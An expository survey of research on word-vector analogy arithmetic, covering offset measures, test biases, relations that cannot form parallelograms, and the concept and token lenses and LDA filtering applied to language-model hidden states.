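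Researchers disagree about why b' wins so often. Schluter found that 99% of GloVe's operand errors on the 2013 test were b', and concluded that a and b are often so close together that a − b is almost zero. Rogers and colleagues also suggest that the offset is typically small. Fournier and colleagues reply that this can't be the reason, because the offsets in word2vec are about as long as the word vectors. An example offset about as long as the true offset from b' to a' misses a' because it points in the wrong direction, not because it is too short. In the noise model, the offset is also long but mostly noise. In 4,096 dimensions, a − b has an expected squared length of 919, and meaning contributes only 100 of that.

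### How much of the score comes from the offset?

A test that excludes the operands from the possible answers can give the right answer even if the offset is useless. The nearest word to "banana" may well be "bananas", so once "banana" is excluded, adding a small vector in any direction could produce the right plural.

Linzen tested this by removing the offset and returning the nearest neighbour of b'. On the plural questions, this was right 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it was still right 45% of the time. Across all the questions, the full arithmetic scored 60%, adding a and b' without subtracting b scored 31%, and b' alone scored 24%. So the offset contributed, but much less than the 60% score suggests.

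These baselines can change which vectors look best. Linzen compared vectors trained with context windows of two, five and ten words on either side. The two-word vectors had the lowest score, 53%, but b' alone scored only 11% with them, so they gave the most evidence of consistent offsets.

Linzen also reversed each question, so that "debug is to debugging as scream is to what" became "debugging is to debug as screaming is to what". Parallel offsets stay parallel when both are reversed, so a true measure of consistency shouldn't change. But the average score fell by 11 percentage points, and for the capitals of well-known countries it fell from 90% to 53%. The changes in score correlated (r = 0.72) with changes in the score from b' alone, which suggests that much of the difference comes from how closely other words surround each word.

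Rogers and colleagues found the same dependence on similarity in GloVe. The arithmetic succeeded 1.3% of the time when the cosine between b' and the right answer was below 0.1, and 85.5% of the time when it was between 0.8 and 0.9. This could explain why the arithmetic works better on inflections than on derivations, since different forms of the same word tend to appear in similar contexts.

The result depends on the choice of example pair as well as on similarity. Rogers and colleagues tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" with ten different example pairs. The pair "apply" and "reapply" gave the right answer, while the other nine gave "fiancée", "betrothed", "eloped", "marries" or "marrying". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same each time, so the offsets of the example pairs must have differed.

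The vectors contain more information about these relations than the arithmetic recovers. Rogers and colleagues also tested LRCos, a method that trains a classifier on many example answers and then picks a word that belongs to their class and is close to the question word. For "king", it would pick a word close to "king" that the classifier identifies as female. LRCos was right on 44.3% of the BATS questions with the operands excluded and 44.7% with them allowed. The comparison isn't like for like, because LRCos learns from many examples and the arithmetic uses only one. But it shows that a failed analogy is weak evidence that the vectors don't represent the relation.

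### Measuring the offsets directly

One could avoid these problems by comparing the offsets themselves. Fournier and colleagues do this with two scores.

The offset concentration score is the average cosine between the offsets of all the pairs in a relation. It is 1 if they are all parallel, and about 0 if their directions are random. However, the score can be high even if the vectors don't encode which capital belongs to which country. If the countries form one cluster and the capitals form another, the offset from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction.

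For example, if Greece is at (0, 0), China at (0, 1), Athens at (10, 1) and Beijing at (10, 0), the offsets from each country to its capital have a cosine of 0.98. If we pair Greece with Beijing and China with Athens instead, the cosine is 1, so the wrong pairing gives more parallel offsets. Athens − Greece + China is (10, 2), and the nearest word is Athens. If we exclude the operands, the answer is Beijing, but only because no other capital is left.

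The pairing consistency score controls for clusters. Fournier and colleagues kept the first word of each pair, shuffled the second words among the pairs, and computed the cosines between the resulting offsets. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine between two true offsets is higher than one between two shuffled offsets, averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 0.5 means the true offsets are no more parallel than the shuffled ones. The table gives the results for word2vec.

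| BATS relations | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivations | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

True pairs are clearly more parallel than shuffled ones for inflections. For encyclopedic relations, most of the parallelism survives shuffling, so it comes mainly from clusters. When Fournier and colleagues paired random words from two unrelated encyclopedic categories, the average cosine was 0.260, higher than for the true relations. These figures are averages over ten relations, so a single relation, such as capitals, could be more consistent than the group.

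The two kinds of test can rank vectors differently. ConceptNet Numberbatch, a set of word vectors that draws on a hand-built knowledge base, scored 36.0% on the standard test for inflections, compared with word2vec's 68.6%, but its pairing consistency was higher, at 0.924 compared with 0.851. GPT-2's input embeddings had a pairing consistency of 0.651 for inflections and 0.513, barely above chance, for encyclopedic relations. Hidden states in later layers could score differently.

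Fournier and colleagues see their results as a partial answer to the critics. They agree that researchers should abandon the standard test but conclude that word vectors do encode some relations as directions. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, repeat both conclusions and reject one proposed explanation of the regularities, which treats analogies as a kind of paraphrase.

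Some researchers compare each offset with the average direction of all the offsets, which gives much higher numbers than comparing the offsets in pairs. The average includes the offset itself, so even 50 perpendicular offsets have a cosine of 0.14 with their average. For 50 offsets with an average pairwise cosine of 0.295, as for inflections, the cosine with the average is 0.56. The two measures should therefore not be compared without a correction.

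### Candidates, chance and distance

A test's list of candidate answers strongly affects its difficulty. The 2013 tests used a whole vocabulary, while Feucht and colleagues, testing Llama-2-7b, used only the words that appear in the task. The task on well-known capitals has 506 questions, one for every ordered choice of two different country-capital pairs out of 23, so it contains 46 words. A random guess among them would be right about 2% of the time. If the arithmetic only narrowed the answer to the 23 capitals, a guess among those would be right about 4% of the time.

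Under the noise model, a short list helps because fewer wrong words can beat the right answer by chance. Suppose the noise is normally distributed, with D² = 100, s² = 0.1 and 4,096 dimensions as before. A wrong word that isn't an operand, and whose meaning is at a squared distance of 100 from the answer's, then beats the right answer about 0.3% of the time. On average, about 0.1 such words would beat it in a list of 40, compared with about 28 in a list of 10,000.

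However, Feucht and colleagues seem to have left the operands on the list, since operands account for many of the errors. This makes the test harder, because the query has to be closer to the answer than to either China or Athens. It also makes a success more convincing, because Linzen's method of ignoring the offset would always return b', which is never the right answer. The 47% that raw Llama-2-7b states scored is therefore good evidence that the offsets contribute something. It isn't comparable to the 65.6% that word2vec scored in 2013, because the word2vec test used a longer list that excluded the operands.

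The overall score also depends on the mix of questions. The 2013 test has 4,524 questions about capitals of all countries and 506 about gender, so an average over questions gives capitals about nine times as much weight.

The distance measure also matters. Most tests of word vectors use cosine similarity and scale every vector to length 1 before the arithmetic. Scaling changes the direction of the query, because longer vectors otherwise have more influence on the sum. Schluter tested GloVe both ways, with the operands excluded. The score was 46.2% with scaling and 20.6% without it for 50-dimensional vectors, and 71.9% and 65.3% for 300-dimensional vectors.

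### Parallelogram loss

Other measures need no candidates at all. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, measure how far four vectors are from a parallelogram:

loss = |a − b − a' + b'| / √(|a|² + |b|² + |a'|² + |b'|²)

The numerator is the distance between the query and the right answer, and the denominator adjusts for the size of the vectors. The loss is 0 for a perfect parallelogram and about 1 for four unrelated vectors with mean zero.

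Baek and Tegmark used PCA to reduce hidden states from the middle layer of Qwen models to 20 dimensions. They compared ordinary models with versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The ordinary model generally had the lower loss at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 14 billion the other version had the lower loss for every relation they tested.

A constant shared by all words can lower the loss, because it cancels in the numerator but makes the denominator larger. It doesn't affect the nearest-neighbour test with Euclidean distance. In the earlier example with Greece, Athens, China and Beijing, the numerator and denominator are both 3, so the loss is 1. If we add (10, 0, 0) to every vector, the loss falls to 0.14, although the words' relative positions are unchanged. PCA normally subtracts the mean first, which removes most of this effect. A low loss also doesn't guarantee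 that the right answer is the nearest word, since other words may be closer. A projection fitted to the test words can lower the loss without capturing any meaning.

### Parallel offsets of different lengths

Two offsets can point in the same direction without having the same length. The four words then form a trapezoid instead of a parallelogram:

a − b = ζ(a' − b')

where ζ is a number other than 1. The standard test tolerates some difference in length. If the offsets are exactly parallel, the right answer is closer to the query than b' is as long as the true offset is less than twice as long as the example's. Beyond that, b' wins even with no noise at all.

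Ri, Lee and Verma (2023) tested for both shapes in *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*. They trained word vectors with a simple method that pulls together words that occur near each other and pushes other words apart. They proved that, for this method, ζ depends on how often the four words occur near every other word in the training text, so they could estimate ζ from the text and check whether the vectors had the predicted shape.

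For a parallelogram, they looked for the word nearest to the query. For a trapezoid, they looked for the word w whose offset from b', w − b', had the highest cosine with a − b, whatever its length. They did this for 984 BATS analogies whose word counts closely fitted the theory:

- 210 had an estimated ζ between 0.95 and 1.05. The parallelogram test found the right word for 65% of them.
- 774 had some other value. The trapezoid test found the right word for 80% of them.

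Across all the analogies, the parallelogram test was right only 27% of the time. So even among the analogies that best fit the theory, most had offsets of unequal length. The 984 analogies are a favourable selection, so the high scores don't apply to typical analogies.

Comparing only directions can fail on questions that the usual arithmetic gets right, so it isn't an easy way to raise the score. Fournier and colleagues report that Levy and Goldberg found this in an earlier study of standard word vectors. The usual arithmetic benefits from the similarity between b' and the right answer, which comparing only directions leaves out.

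### Relations that can't form parallelograms

Some relations can't form exact parallelograms however clean the vectors are. Opposites are the simplest case. If possible is the opposite of impossible, then impossible is also the opposite of possible, so the relation contains both (possible, impossible) and (impossible, possible). An exact parallelogram requires

possible − impossible = impossible − possible

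If the same offset turns "possible" into "impossible" and "impossible" into "possible", then possible − impossible = impossible − possible. This simplifies to 2(possible − impossible) = 0, so the two words must have the same vector. Feucht and colleagues expect poor results on opposites for this reason.

The proof applies only if the relation includes each pair in both orders. The examples in the 2013 test put the plain adjective first, as in (likely, unlikely), so a single negation direction could fit them all. The proof rules out a general direction for "opposite", but it doesn't fully explain a low score on those pairs. Opposites can also lie on parallel lines if ζ may be negative, since reversing a pair only changes the sign of its offset.

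The same argument applies to any relation that goes round in a circle. Suppose "the next day" is a fixed offset r. Going from Monday through the week and back to Monday adds r seven times, so 7r = 0 and r = 0, and all seven days would have the same vector. The circle of weekdays in GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B avoids this because each step points in a different direction.

Many-to-one relations fail for another reason. Chicago and Springfield are both in Illinois, so an exact parallelogram requires

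Chicago − Illinois = Springfield − Illinois

and therefore Chicago = Springfield. Every city in a state would have the same vector. In the same way, a relation between a word and its first letter would make "remember" and "rabbit" identical. Unequal lengths help only a little: the cities could differ, but they would all have to lie on one line through Illinois.

A projection can make a many-to-one relation exact by discarding the differences between cities in the same state. The projected vectors then can't be used to go from a state back to a particular city, because they no longer distinguish Chicago from Springfield. Linzen found a similar asymmetry in ordinary word vectors, where the arithmetic gave the right state for a city 69% of the time but the right city for a state only 17% of the time. Part of the drop must come from the scoring, since a state has many cities and the test accepts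 only one.

These proofs concern exact equality, but the usual test only requires the right word to be nearest, which can be much easier to satisfy. In *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations*, Quigley (2026) looked for linear formulas (with a constant allowed) that give exactly 1 for every word with a certain property and exactly 0 for every other word. None of the tested properties had such a formula in the pretrained GloVe and word2vec vectors, but for most of them, a linear formula with a threshold could separate the words with the property from the rest. Similarly, vector arithmetic can lead to the right state from cities whose vectors differ slightly, if the states' vectors are far enough apart.

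Human judgments don't always fit parallelograms either. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) compared word vectors with people's ratings of how similar two relations are. The parallelogram model matched the ratings better for some relations than for others, and they attribute part of the mismatch to constraints that any vector space imposes. Some analogy questions also have no single right answer. Rogers and colleagues ask what is to a lion as a river is to a trout. A den, the savanna and a zoo are all reasonable, but a test that accepts only one would count the others as errors.

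## Filtering hidden states through the weights of copying heads

Filtering a hidden state for meaning requires first finding the directions that carry meaning. Feucht and colleagues looked for them in the weights of attention heads that copy words from earlier in a text. A head passes on only part of each state it attends to, so if some heads copy a word's meaning and others its written form, their weights should show which directions hold each kind of content.

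### Two ways of copying a word

Token induction heads copy one token at a time. For example, "waxwing" splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". If the word has already appeared and the model reaches "w" again, a token induction head attends to the "ax" that followed the earlier "w" and makes "ax" more likely as the next token.

The French "pommes de terre" and the English "potatoes" split into different numbers of tokens, and none of the French tokens corresponds to "pot" or "atoes", so copying token by token doesn't explain how a model translates. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models also have concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word at once. The idea comes from the psychology of reading. After a brain injury, one patient read "canary" aloud as "parrot", which suggests that he could still access the meanings of words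 but not their letters.

### Finding the heads by patching

A head that copies only "w" has no information about "ax", whereas a head that copies the whole of "waxwing" does. Feucht and colleagues built a test on this difference, using activation patching:

1. Write a clean prompt that contains some random tokens, then "waxwing", then a line break, then the same random tokens again, and finally "w". The model can predict "ax" by copying.
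2. Make a corrupted prompt by replacing everything before the line break with other random tokens, so that there is no "waxwing" to copy.
3. Run the clean prompt and save one head's output at the last random token, just before the final "w".
4. Run the corrupted prompt with the saved output in place of the head's own output at that position, and measure how much the probability of "ax" rises.

The corrupted prompt already supplies "w", so a rise in "ax" means the head's output held information about more than the next token. Later layers also have to carry that information from the patched position to the position of "w", so the test detects only information that the rest of the model uses.

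The concept copying score of a head is the average rise over a set of words or names:

score = average of [P(c₂ with the patch) − P(c₂ without it)]

Here c₂ is the second token of the word. For token heads, Feucht and colleagues used random tokens instead of a word and measured the probability of the next token. They scored every head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. The concepts were 1,024 names from a dataset of facts such as "Paul Chambers plays bass", so selecting the heads involved no analogies.

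Few heads were near the top of both rankings, and the scores were uncorrelated or negatively correlated, depending on the model. The concept heads were mostly in the early-to-middle layers, while the token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers.

A head could get a high concept score by copying any list of tokens, whether or not they form a word. Feucht and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much each head raised the probability of the second token in a random sequence. Some heads raised it, but in every model the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names.

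The attention patterns also fit the proposal. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", its top token heads attend to the next token to be copied, and its top concept heads attend to "ane", the end of the word. Across all heads in that model, the concept copying score had a correlation of 0.44 with attention to a word's last token, and the token copying score had a correlation of 0.63 with attention to the next token. Some heads do both, such as head 2 in layer 11, which has the third-highest token score but also attends to the ends of words.

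Single heads have tiny effects. In Llama-2-7b, head 1 in layer 14 has the highest concept score, and it raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011. That was still roughly ten times the score of the next head. The lens described below uses the top 80 of the model's 1,024 heads, so most of those 80 must score below 0.0001, and noise could easily affect which heads make the list. Experiments on many heads together provide stronger evidence.

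### What the two sets of heads do

Feucht and colleagues disabled the top heads in each ranking and measured which tasks the model then did worse on. To disable a head, they replaced its output at every position with its average output on 1,024 unrelated documents. Each prompt contained a numbered list of ten words and then a second list that matched the first item by item, and the model had to supply the second list's tenth item. In some tasks the second list contained translations, synonyms or antonyms. In others it repeated the first list exactly, and the items were either English words or nonsense made of random tokens. Each task had 1,024 prompts, and an answer counted as correct if its first token was right.

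| Task (Llama-2-7b) | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls quickly | Little effect |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little effect | Accuracy collapses |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |

The model can still copy English words with either set of heads disabled, because it can copy them by meaning or token by token. If disabling heads had damaged the model in general, disabling each set would have hurt the same tasks.

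With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences instead of copying them. For instance, "in many cases have caught myself" became "I have caught myself many times". Given a short Python loop to copy, Llama-3-8b wrote a one-line expression that does the same thing.

The separation is less clean in other results. In Pythia-6.9b, disabling token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. In OLMo-2-7b, disabling concept heads also damaged nonsense copying. In Llama-2-7b, disabling concept heads harmed translation less for French words that are a single token, perhaps because a token head can copy such a word whole.

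Feucht and colleagues used a translation experiment to test what the concept heads' outputs contain. One prompt asked Llama-2-7b to translate the Spanish "niño" (child) into Italian, and another asked it to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. When they moved the outputs of the top concept heads from the first prompt into the second, the model produced the Chinese word for "child". So the outputs seem to carry the word's meaning without fixing the language of the model's answer.

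Filtering worked best with about 80 heads. In *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, Feucht (2026) reports a success rate of almost 40%, close to the model's ordinary accuracy at translating from Japanese into Chinese. The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it contained the right word or was part of it.

Patching the heads that produce function vectors had the opposite effect. Moving their outputs from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one made the model answer in English but kept the German word's meaning. The two groups overlap, however. In both Llama models, the top concept head is also the top function-vector head by a wide margin, so the concept heads probably carry some information about the task as well as the word's meaning.

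### From heads to a lens

In the earlier formula, an attention head multiplies each hidden state it attends to by W_O W_V, its OV matrix. If the head put all its attention on one position with hidden state x, it would add W_O W_V x to the residual stream.

In Llama-2-7b, W_V maps a hidden state x from 4,096 dimensions to 128, and W_O maps the result back to 4,096. The OV matrix therefore has rank at most 128, so its output depends on at most 128 independent directions in x and is unaffected by the rest.

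Feucht and colleagues added up the OV matrices of the top k concept heads to get a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix:

L = Σ W_O W_V, summed over the top k heads

This matrix is called the concept lens. The token lens is the same sum over the top k token heads. Multiplying a hidden state by the concept lens gives the combined output the concept heads would write if they all attended only to that state.

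The lens applies heads from different layers to a hidden state from a single layer. Feucht and colleagues justify this mainly by noting that an earlier study of function vectors also summed heads across layers successfully. They suggest that states in the middle layers may be similar enough to be interchangeable. Another reason the lens only approximates the real heads is that its formula leaves out the rescaling a Llama model applies to each hidden state before a layer's heads process it.

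On the project page for *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues demonstrate the concept lens on "cardinals", which splits into the tokens "card" and "inals". They multiplied the hidden state at "inals" by the lens and then by the model's unembedding vectors. The top-scoring tokens related to sport, Catholicism or birds, depending on the sentence containing the word. The state at "inals" therefore already contained the right sense of the word, and the lens made it readable.

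The value of k affects how well the arithmetic works. Feucht and colleagues took k = 80 from the earlier work, where it gave the best results in the translation experiment and was also the number of disabled concept heads that best separated translation from nonsense copying. They therefore chose both the heads and their number using experiments on copying and translation, without using the analogy questions. This makes the analogy results much more convincing than if the researchers had searched for whichever filter solved the analogies.

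### The arithmetic, step by step

Feucht and colleagues started from the Llama-2-7b states described earlier, each saved at a word's last token after a chosen layer, with the task's fixed phrase in front of the word. For an analogy such as Athens − Greece + China, they then did the following:

1. Multiply each saved state by a matrix L.
2. Compute La − Lb + Lb', where a is Athens, b is Greece and b' is China.
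3. Find the nearest of all the transformed words in the task, and count the answer as correct only if it is Beijing.

They compared four choices of L: the concept lens, the token lens, the sum of the OV matrices of all the model's heads, and the identity matrix, which leaves the raw states unchanged.

The concept lens raised accuracy on capital cities from 47% to 80%, and it also did best on family words, such as son − daughter + mom = dad. The token lens usually did best on questions where the spelling changes, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

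One lens helps most with meaning and the other with written form, although both use 80 heads and the same formula. This is the best evidence that the choice of heads matters, because if multiplying by any 80 OV matrices cleaned up the states, both lenses should help with the same questions.

The 47% is probably the score for raw states at their best layer, because Feucht and colleagues' project page gives about 50% as the most that raw states can achieve. The 80% is probably a best-layer score too. Picking the best layer on the same questions used for the final score raises each method's score a little, but it could hardly create a gap of 33 percentage points if the same layers were available to both methods.

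Each of the 23 well-known capitals is the right answer in 22 questions and an operand in another 22, so one badly placed capital could affect 44 of the 506 questions, or about 9%. The gap is much larger than that, but a difference of a few points between two methods would mean little.

Feucht and colleagues don't say in the paper or the code's documentation whether "nearest" means the smallest distance or the highest cosine similarity. This affects how to interpret the gain. If they used distance, the concept lens must have reduced content that varies between words, because content shared by every word can't affect a ranking by distance. If they used cosine similarity, some of the gain could come from shrinking a large component that all the words share.

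The documentation doesn't cover the treatment of operands either, but the operand errors mentioned earlier show that the test allowed them as answers.

### Compared with asking the model

Feucht and colleagues also gave Llama-2-7b the same tasks as ordinary prompts, with five solved examples before each question. They treat the model's accuracy on these prompts as the best it could do on each task. On capital cities, arithmetic with the concept lens matched that accuracy.

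The prompted model's score is a useful comparison but not a strict upper limit. The prompted model sees five examples and has to produce the answer from its entire vocabulary, whereas the arithmetic uses one example pair and only has to pick the right word from a short list. Equal scores therefore show that the filtered states contain enough information, in a simple enough arrangement, to identify most of the capitals, but they don't show that one subtraction and one addition can replace the model's own computation.

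The arithmetic did less well on some tasks that look easier, such as forming present participles. Feucht and colleagues find this odd. Many of the wrong answers on these tasks were words already used in the arithmetic.

The concept lens may fail on participles because different forms of a verb have nearly the same meaning. A filter that keeps only meaning would put "dance" and "dancing" very close together, and likewise "code" and "coding". The offset coding − code would then be very short, so adding it to "dance" would hardly move the query, and the nearest word would still be "dance". The token lens also makes errors on participles, but those must have a different cause.

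### Where the lenses fail

The fixed phrases were the same for all four choices of L, so they don't explain the gain from the lenses. Without them, accuracy was slightly higher on the well-known capitals and on pairs like Brazil and Brazilian, but much lower on currencies. Some phrases fit the two halves of a pair in different senses. For example, "in" introduces a place in "pay in Algeria" but a currency in "pay in dinars".

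Feucht and colleagues also tested tasks that other researchers had compiled to study function vectors. Vector arithmetic failed on many of them. Some involve relations that can't form exact parallelograms, such as the one between a word and its first letter. The token lens made first-letter answers much more accurate than raw states did, but still not accurate enough for the task to count as a success.

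Other tasks involve knowledge that might not be available in a simple form at the last token of a name. One is to find the state that contains a national park, such as California for Sequoia National Park. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this relation may be too complex for the model to encode directly in the arrangement of its hidden states. The same set includes musicians and their instruments, products and their makers, and film reviews labelled positive or negative. The experiments therefore went beyond single words, but the clear successes are on short, common words.

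The choice of phrase may also have hurt some of these tasks. For translation from English to French, every word, English or French, followed a French phrase meaning "Here is a random word in French:". This keeps the context constant, as the method requires, but gives the model a false description of half the words.

### The all-heads control

Comparing against the sum of all the OV matrices tests whether selecting the 80 heads matters. Each head reads only part of a hidden state, and the sum emphasizes directions that many heads read in similar ways. Multiplying by the sum might therefore reduce non-semantic interference even without selecting heads.

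For most of the 14 tasks from the 2013 test, the better of the two targeted lenses beat the all-heads sum. Capitals and family words are among them. But Feucht and colleagues report three exceptions:

- adjectives and adverbs, such as amazing and amazingly;
- comparatives, such as big and bigger;
- superlatives, such as great and greatest.

On these tasks, there is no evidence that selecting concept or token heads helps. The first exception complicates the account of the token lens, because Feucht and colleagues use "quick" and "quickly" as an example of the surface changes it handles well. The token lens may well handle them, but a sum over every head in the model does too.

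Perhaps these questions depend on both meaning and spelling. "Bigger" differs from "big" in both, and a sum over all the heads could keep both kinds of information. But "cow" and "cows" also differ in both, and a targeted lens did beat the all-heads sum on plural nouns, so the exceptions remain unexplained.

The control could also match the targeted lenses more closely. It sums 1,024 matrices where they sum 80, and it draws equally on every layer, while the concept heads are concentrated in the early-to-middle layers. A fairer control would use 80 heads picked at random from the same layers as the concept heads. If it did nearly as well on capitals, the gain would have more to do with the layers than with copying. None of the four settings tests this explanation, although the different results for the concept and token lenses make it less likely.

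### What counts as interference

Which part of a hidden state counts as interference depends on the task. The "-ing" in "coding" is irrelevant to a question about what coding is, so a filter that isolates meaning should remove it. In an analogy that turns "dance" into "dancing", the "-ing" is most of the answer, but the arithmetic also has to preserve the meaning of "dance" so that the result isn't "coding" or "singing".

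So a filter can help one analogy and ruin another, even when the hidden states are the same. The concept lens, for example, fails on "search" and "searches", apparently because it filters out the content that distinguishes the two forms. Feucht and colleagues conclude that anyone making a claim about the geometry of hidden states needs to specify which information it concerns.

They also speculate on their project page that the model itself benefits from this arrangement. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found that later feed-forward layers can add a vector that turns a country into its capital. Those layers may have learned to work with the output of the concept heads.

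### Is the lens a projection onto a subspace?

Feucht and colleagues found that both lenses are full-rank matrices, which can be inverted, so in principle nothing in the hidden state is lost. The title of the arithmetic paper refers to concept and token subspaces, and a single head does read from a subspace, because the output of its OV matrix depends on at most 128 dimensions of the hidden state. But the lens sums 80 heads, and 32 are enough to cover all 4,096 dimensions if each reads a separate part.

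A filter can remove interference without discarding anything by making some directions count for less. In the earlier example with a spelling axis, the query was (1, 1, 3), Beijing was (1, 1, 0) and Tokyo was (2, 1, 3), so Tokyo was the nearest word. Multiplying every spelling coordinate by 0.1 changes the query to (1, 1, 0.3), which is 0.3 away from Beijing and 1 away from Tokyo, so the nearest word is now Beijing, the right answer. No spelling information is lost, since multiplying by 10 would restore it. Any factor below one-third would have worked.

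A general matrix does the same thing along directions that needn't line up with the coordinates. The singular value decomposition finds, for any matrix L, a set of perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂ and so on, and a stretching factor σ for each one, called a singular value. The squared distance between two transformed states x and y is then

|Lx − Ly|² = σ₁² (v₁ · (x − y))² + σ₂² (v₂ · (x − y))² + …

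The lens therefore changes how much each direction contributes to the distance. If one direction's singular value is a tenth of another's, the same difference between two words contributes a hundredth as much along it. An orthogonal projection is the special case where every singular value is 1 or 0.

Feucht and colleagues tested how many of these directions the arithmetic requires. They repeated it with only the r largest singular values of each lens, setting the rest to zero, for various values of r. Accuracy held up for r as low as 256, one-sixteenth of the 4,096 dimensions. They interpret this to mean that the lenses in effect project the states onto a lower-dimensional subspace.

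The result supports part of that interpretation. With r = 256, the lens uses only a 256-dimensional subspace, so that subspace holds enough information for the arithmetic. But removing the other 3,840 directions didn't improve the arithmetic. Feucht points this out too, and adds that the full lens can't be a projection onto a true subspace because it isn't low-rank.

Removing the other 3,840 directions did not raise accuracy, so it seems the full lens had already made them too small to add much error. That leaves two possible sources for the improvement over raw states: shrinking those directions almost to nothing, or changing the relative weights of the remaining 256.

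A simple experiment could show whether the gain comes from discarding the other directions or from weighting the remaining ones unequally. It would keep the same 256 input directions but give them all a singular value of 1, which turns the lens into an orthogonal projection. If accuracy on capitals stayed near 80%, discarding the other directions would be enough to explain the gain. If it fell back towards 47%, the unequal weights would account for most of the gain. Feucht and colleagues don't report this test. The earlier noise model shows that discarding dimensions can be enough in principle, but it assumes equally strong noise in every direction, which isn't true of real hidden states.

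Feucht and colleagues also cut the token lens and the all-heads sum to 256 dimensions, and performance didn't drop there either, so the result isn't specific to meaning. Low effective dimension may be a general property of summed OV matrices, in which case it is weak evidence about how Llama-2-7b represents concepts.

### Beyond Llama-2-7b

All of these arithmetic results come from a short 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper and use one model, released in 2023. Feucht and colleagues found concept heads in three other models but didn't use them for arithmetic, and their released code covers only Llama-2-7b. In January 2026, Feucht was unsure whether to expand the work into a full paper.

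Testing Pythia-6.9b would help show whether the filtering works because concept and token heads are separate. These heads overlap more in Pythia than in Llama-2-7b, and disabling Pythia's token heads damages tasks that depend on meaning. If the filtering depends on separate heads, the concept and token lenses should give less distinct results in Pythia. The explanation would need to change if the lenses worked just as well in both models.

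Other researchers have extended the lens to images. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) applies the same construction to Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. It sums the OV matrices of "verbalization heads" across layers and multiplies the hidden states of image tokens by the result. The lens's top prediction was "cloud" at a patch of sky, and it produced the corresponding word at patches that contained writing. The lens revealed such content from early layers onwards. This is good evidence that summed OV matrices can extract meaning in a newer and quite different model, but it doesn't test whether the extracted vectors form parallelograms.

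*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also presents a "Concept Lens", but that method uses the language model itself to help rank candidate concepts for a hidden state, so its results are not a replication of Feucht and colleagues' work.

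## Removing unwanted content with labelled examples

The concept lens gets its directions from a model's weights. Another approach looks for directions in the hidden states, using labelled examples. For instance, word pairs sorted by relation show which directions pairs with the same relation share, and words labelled singular or plural show which directions separate the two groups.

### Linear discriminant analysis

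Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes vectors sorted into classes and looks for directions along which the classes are far apart and each class is narrow. It maximizes the ratio

J(w) = (wᵀ S_B w) / (wᵀ S_W w)

where w is a direction, S_B is the covariance matrix of the class averages and S_W is the average covariance matrix within classes. The numerator is the variance between classes along w, and the denominator is the variance within them. With k classes, at most k − 1 independent directions have a ratio above zero, because k averages differ from one another in at most k − 1 dimensions.

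LDA can choose very different directions from PCA, which ignores labels and keeps the directions with the most variance. Suppose the vectors are differences between the two words of a pair, such as Vienna − Austria, and the classes are relations. Along a direction for word length, the variance is 1 between relations and 100 within them. Along a direction for meaning, it is 4 between relations and 1 within them. The total variance is 101 for length and 5 for meaning, so PCA keeps length. LDA instead keeps meaning, because its ratio of between-relation to within-relation variance is 4, compared with 0.01 for length.

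Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *The Geometry of Concepts*, when studying Gemma-2-2b, a small open-weight model from Google. They first searched for parallelograms and trapezoids among the directions found by sparse autoencoders, but found mostly noise. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. To find out why the search failed, they examined the model's hidden states in early layers, using word pairs from an earlier study of function vectors. There, too, four words that should have formed a parallelogram were usually far from doing so.

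At layer 0, the first principal component of the difference vectors mainly tracked the difference in length between the two words' last tokens, and the relationship was roughly linear. This would spoil the comparison of Austria and Vienna with Switzerland and Bern, because "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. Li and colleagues call such directions distractor features, and say they couldn't always tell what a distractor represented.

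They then used LDA to project the hidden states onto a smaller subspace. Pairs from the same relation formed much tighter clusters, and the two countries and their capitals came much closer to forming a trapezoid.

LDA is well suited to this job. In the earlier model, where a hidden state is meaning plus word-specific content plus a constant, the difference between two words is

a − b = [m(a) − m(b)] + [n(a) − n(b)]

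If every pair in a relation has the same offset in meaning, all the variation within the relation comes from the second bracket, the interference. LDA keeps the denominator of J(w) small, so it avoids directions where interference is large.

However, this also means that Li and colleagues fitted the projection to bring pairs with the same relation label close together, and then showed that those pairs lay close together. The paper reports no held-out test of the projection, although it does report accuracy on a 20% test split for a separate claim about sparse autoencoder directions. Some of the tightening could therefore be overfitting, since LDA can produce tight clusters even from arbitrary labels when there are more dimensions than examples.

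Li and colleagues found that LDA separated the relations more easily at layer 12 than in early layers. They measured the clusters with silhouette scores, which compare each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. Overfitting doesn't easily explain this difference, because every layer has the same number of dimensions and so gives LDA about the same freedom to overfit. The difference suggests that the middle layers represent these relations more consistently, though it doesn't show how much of the improvement within a layer is real.

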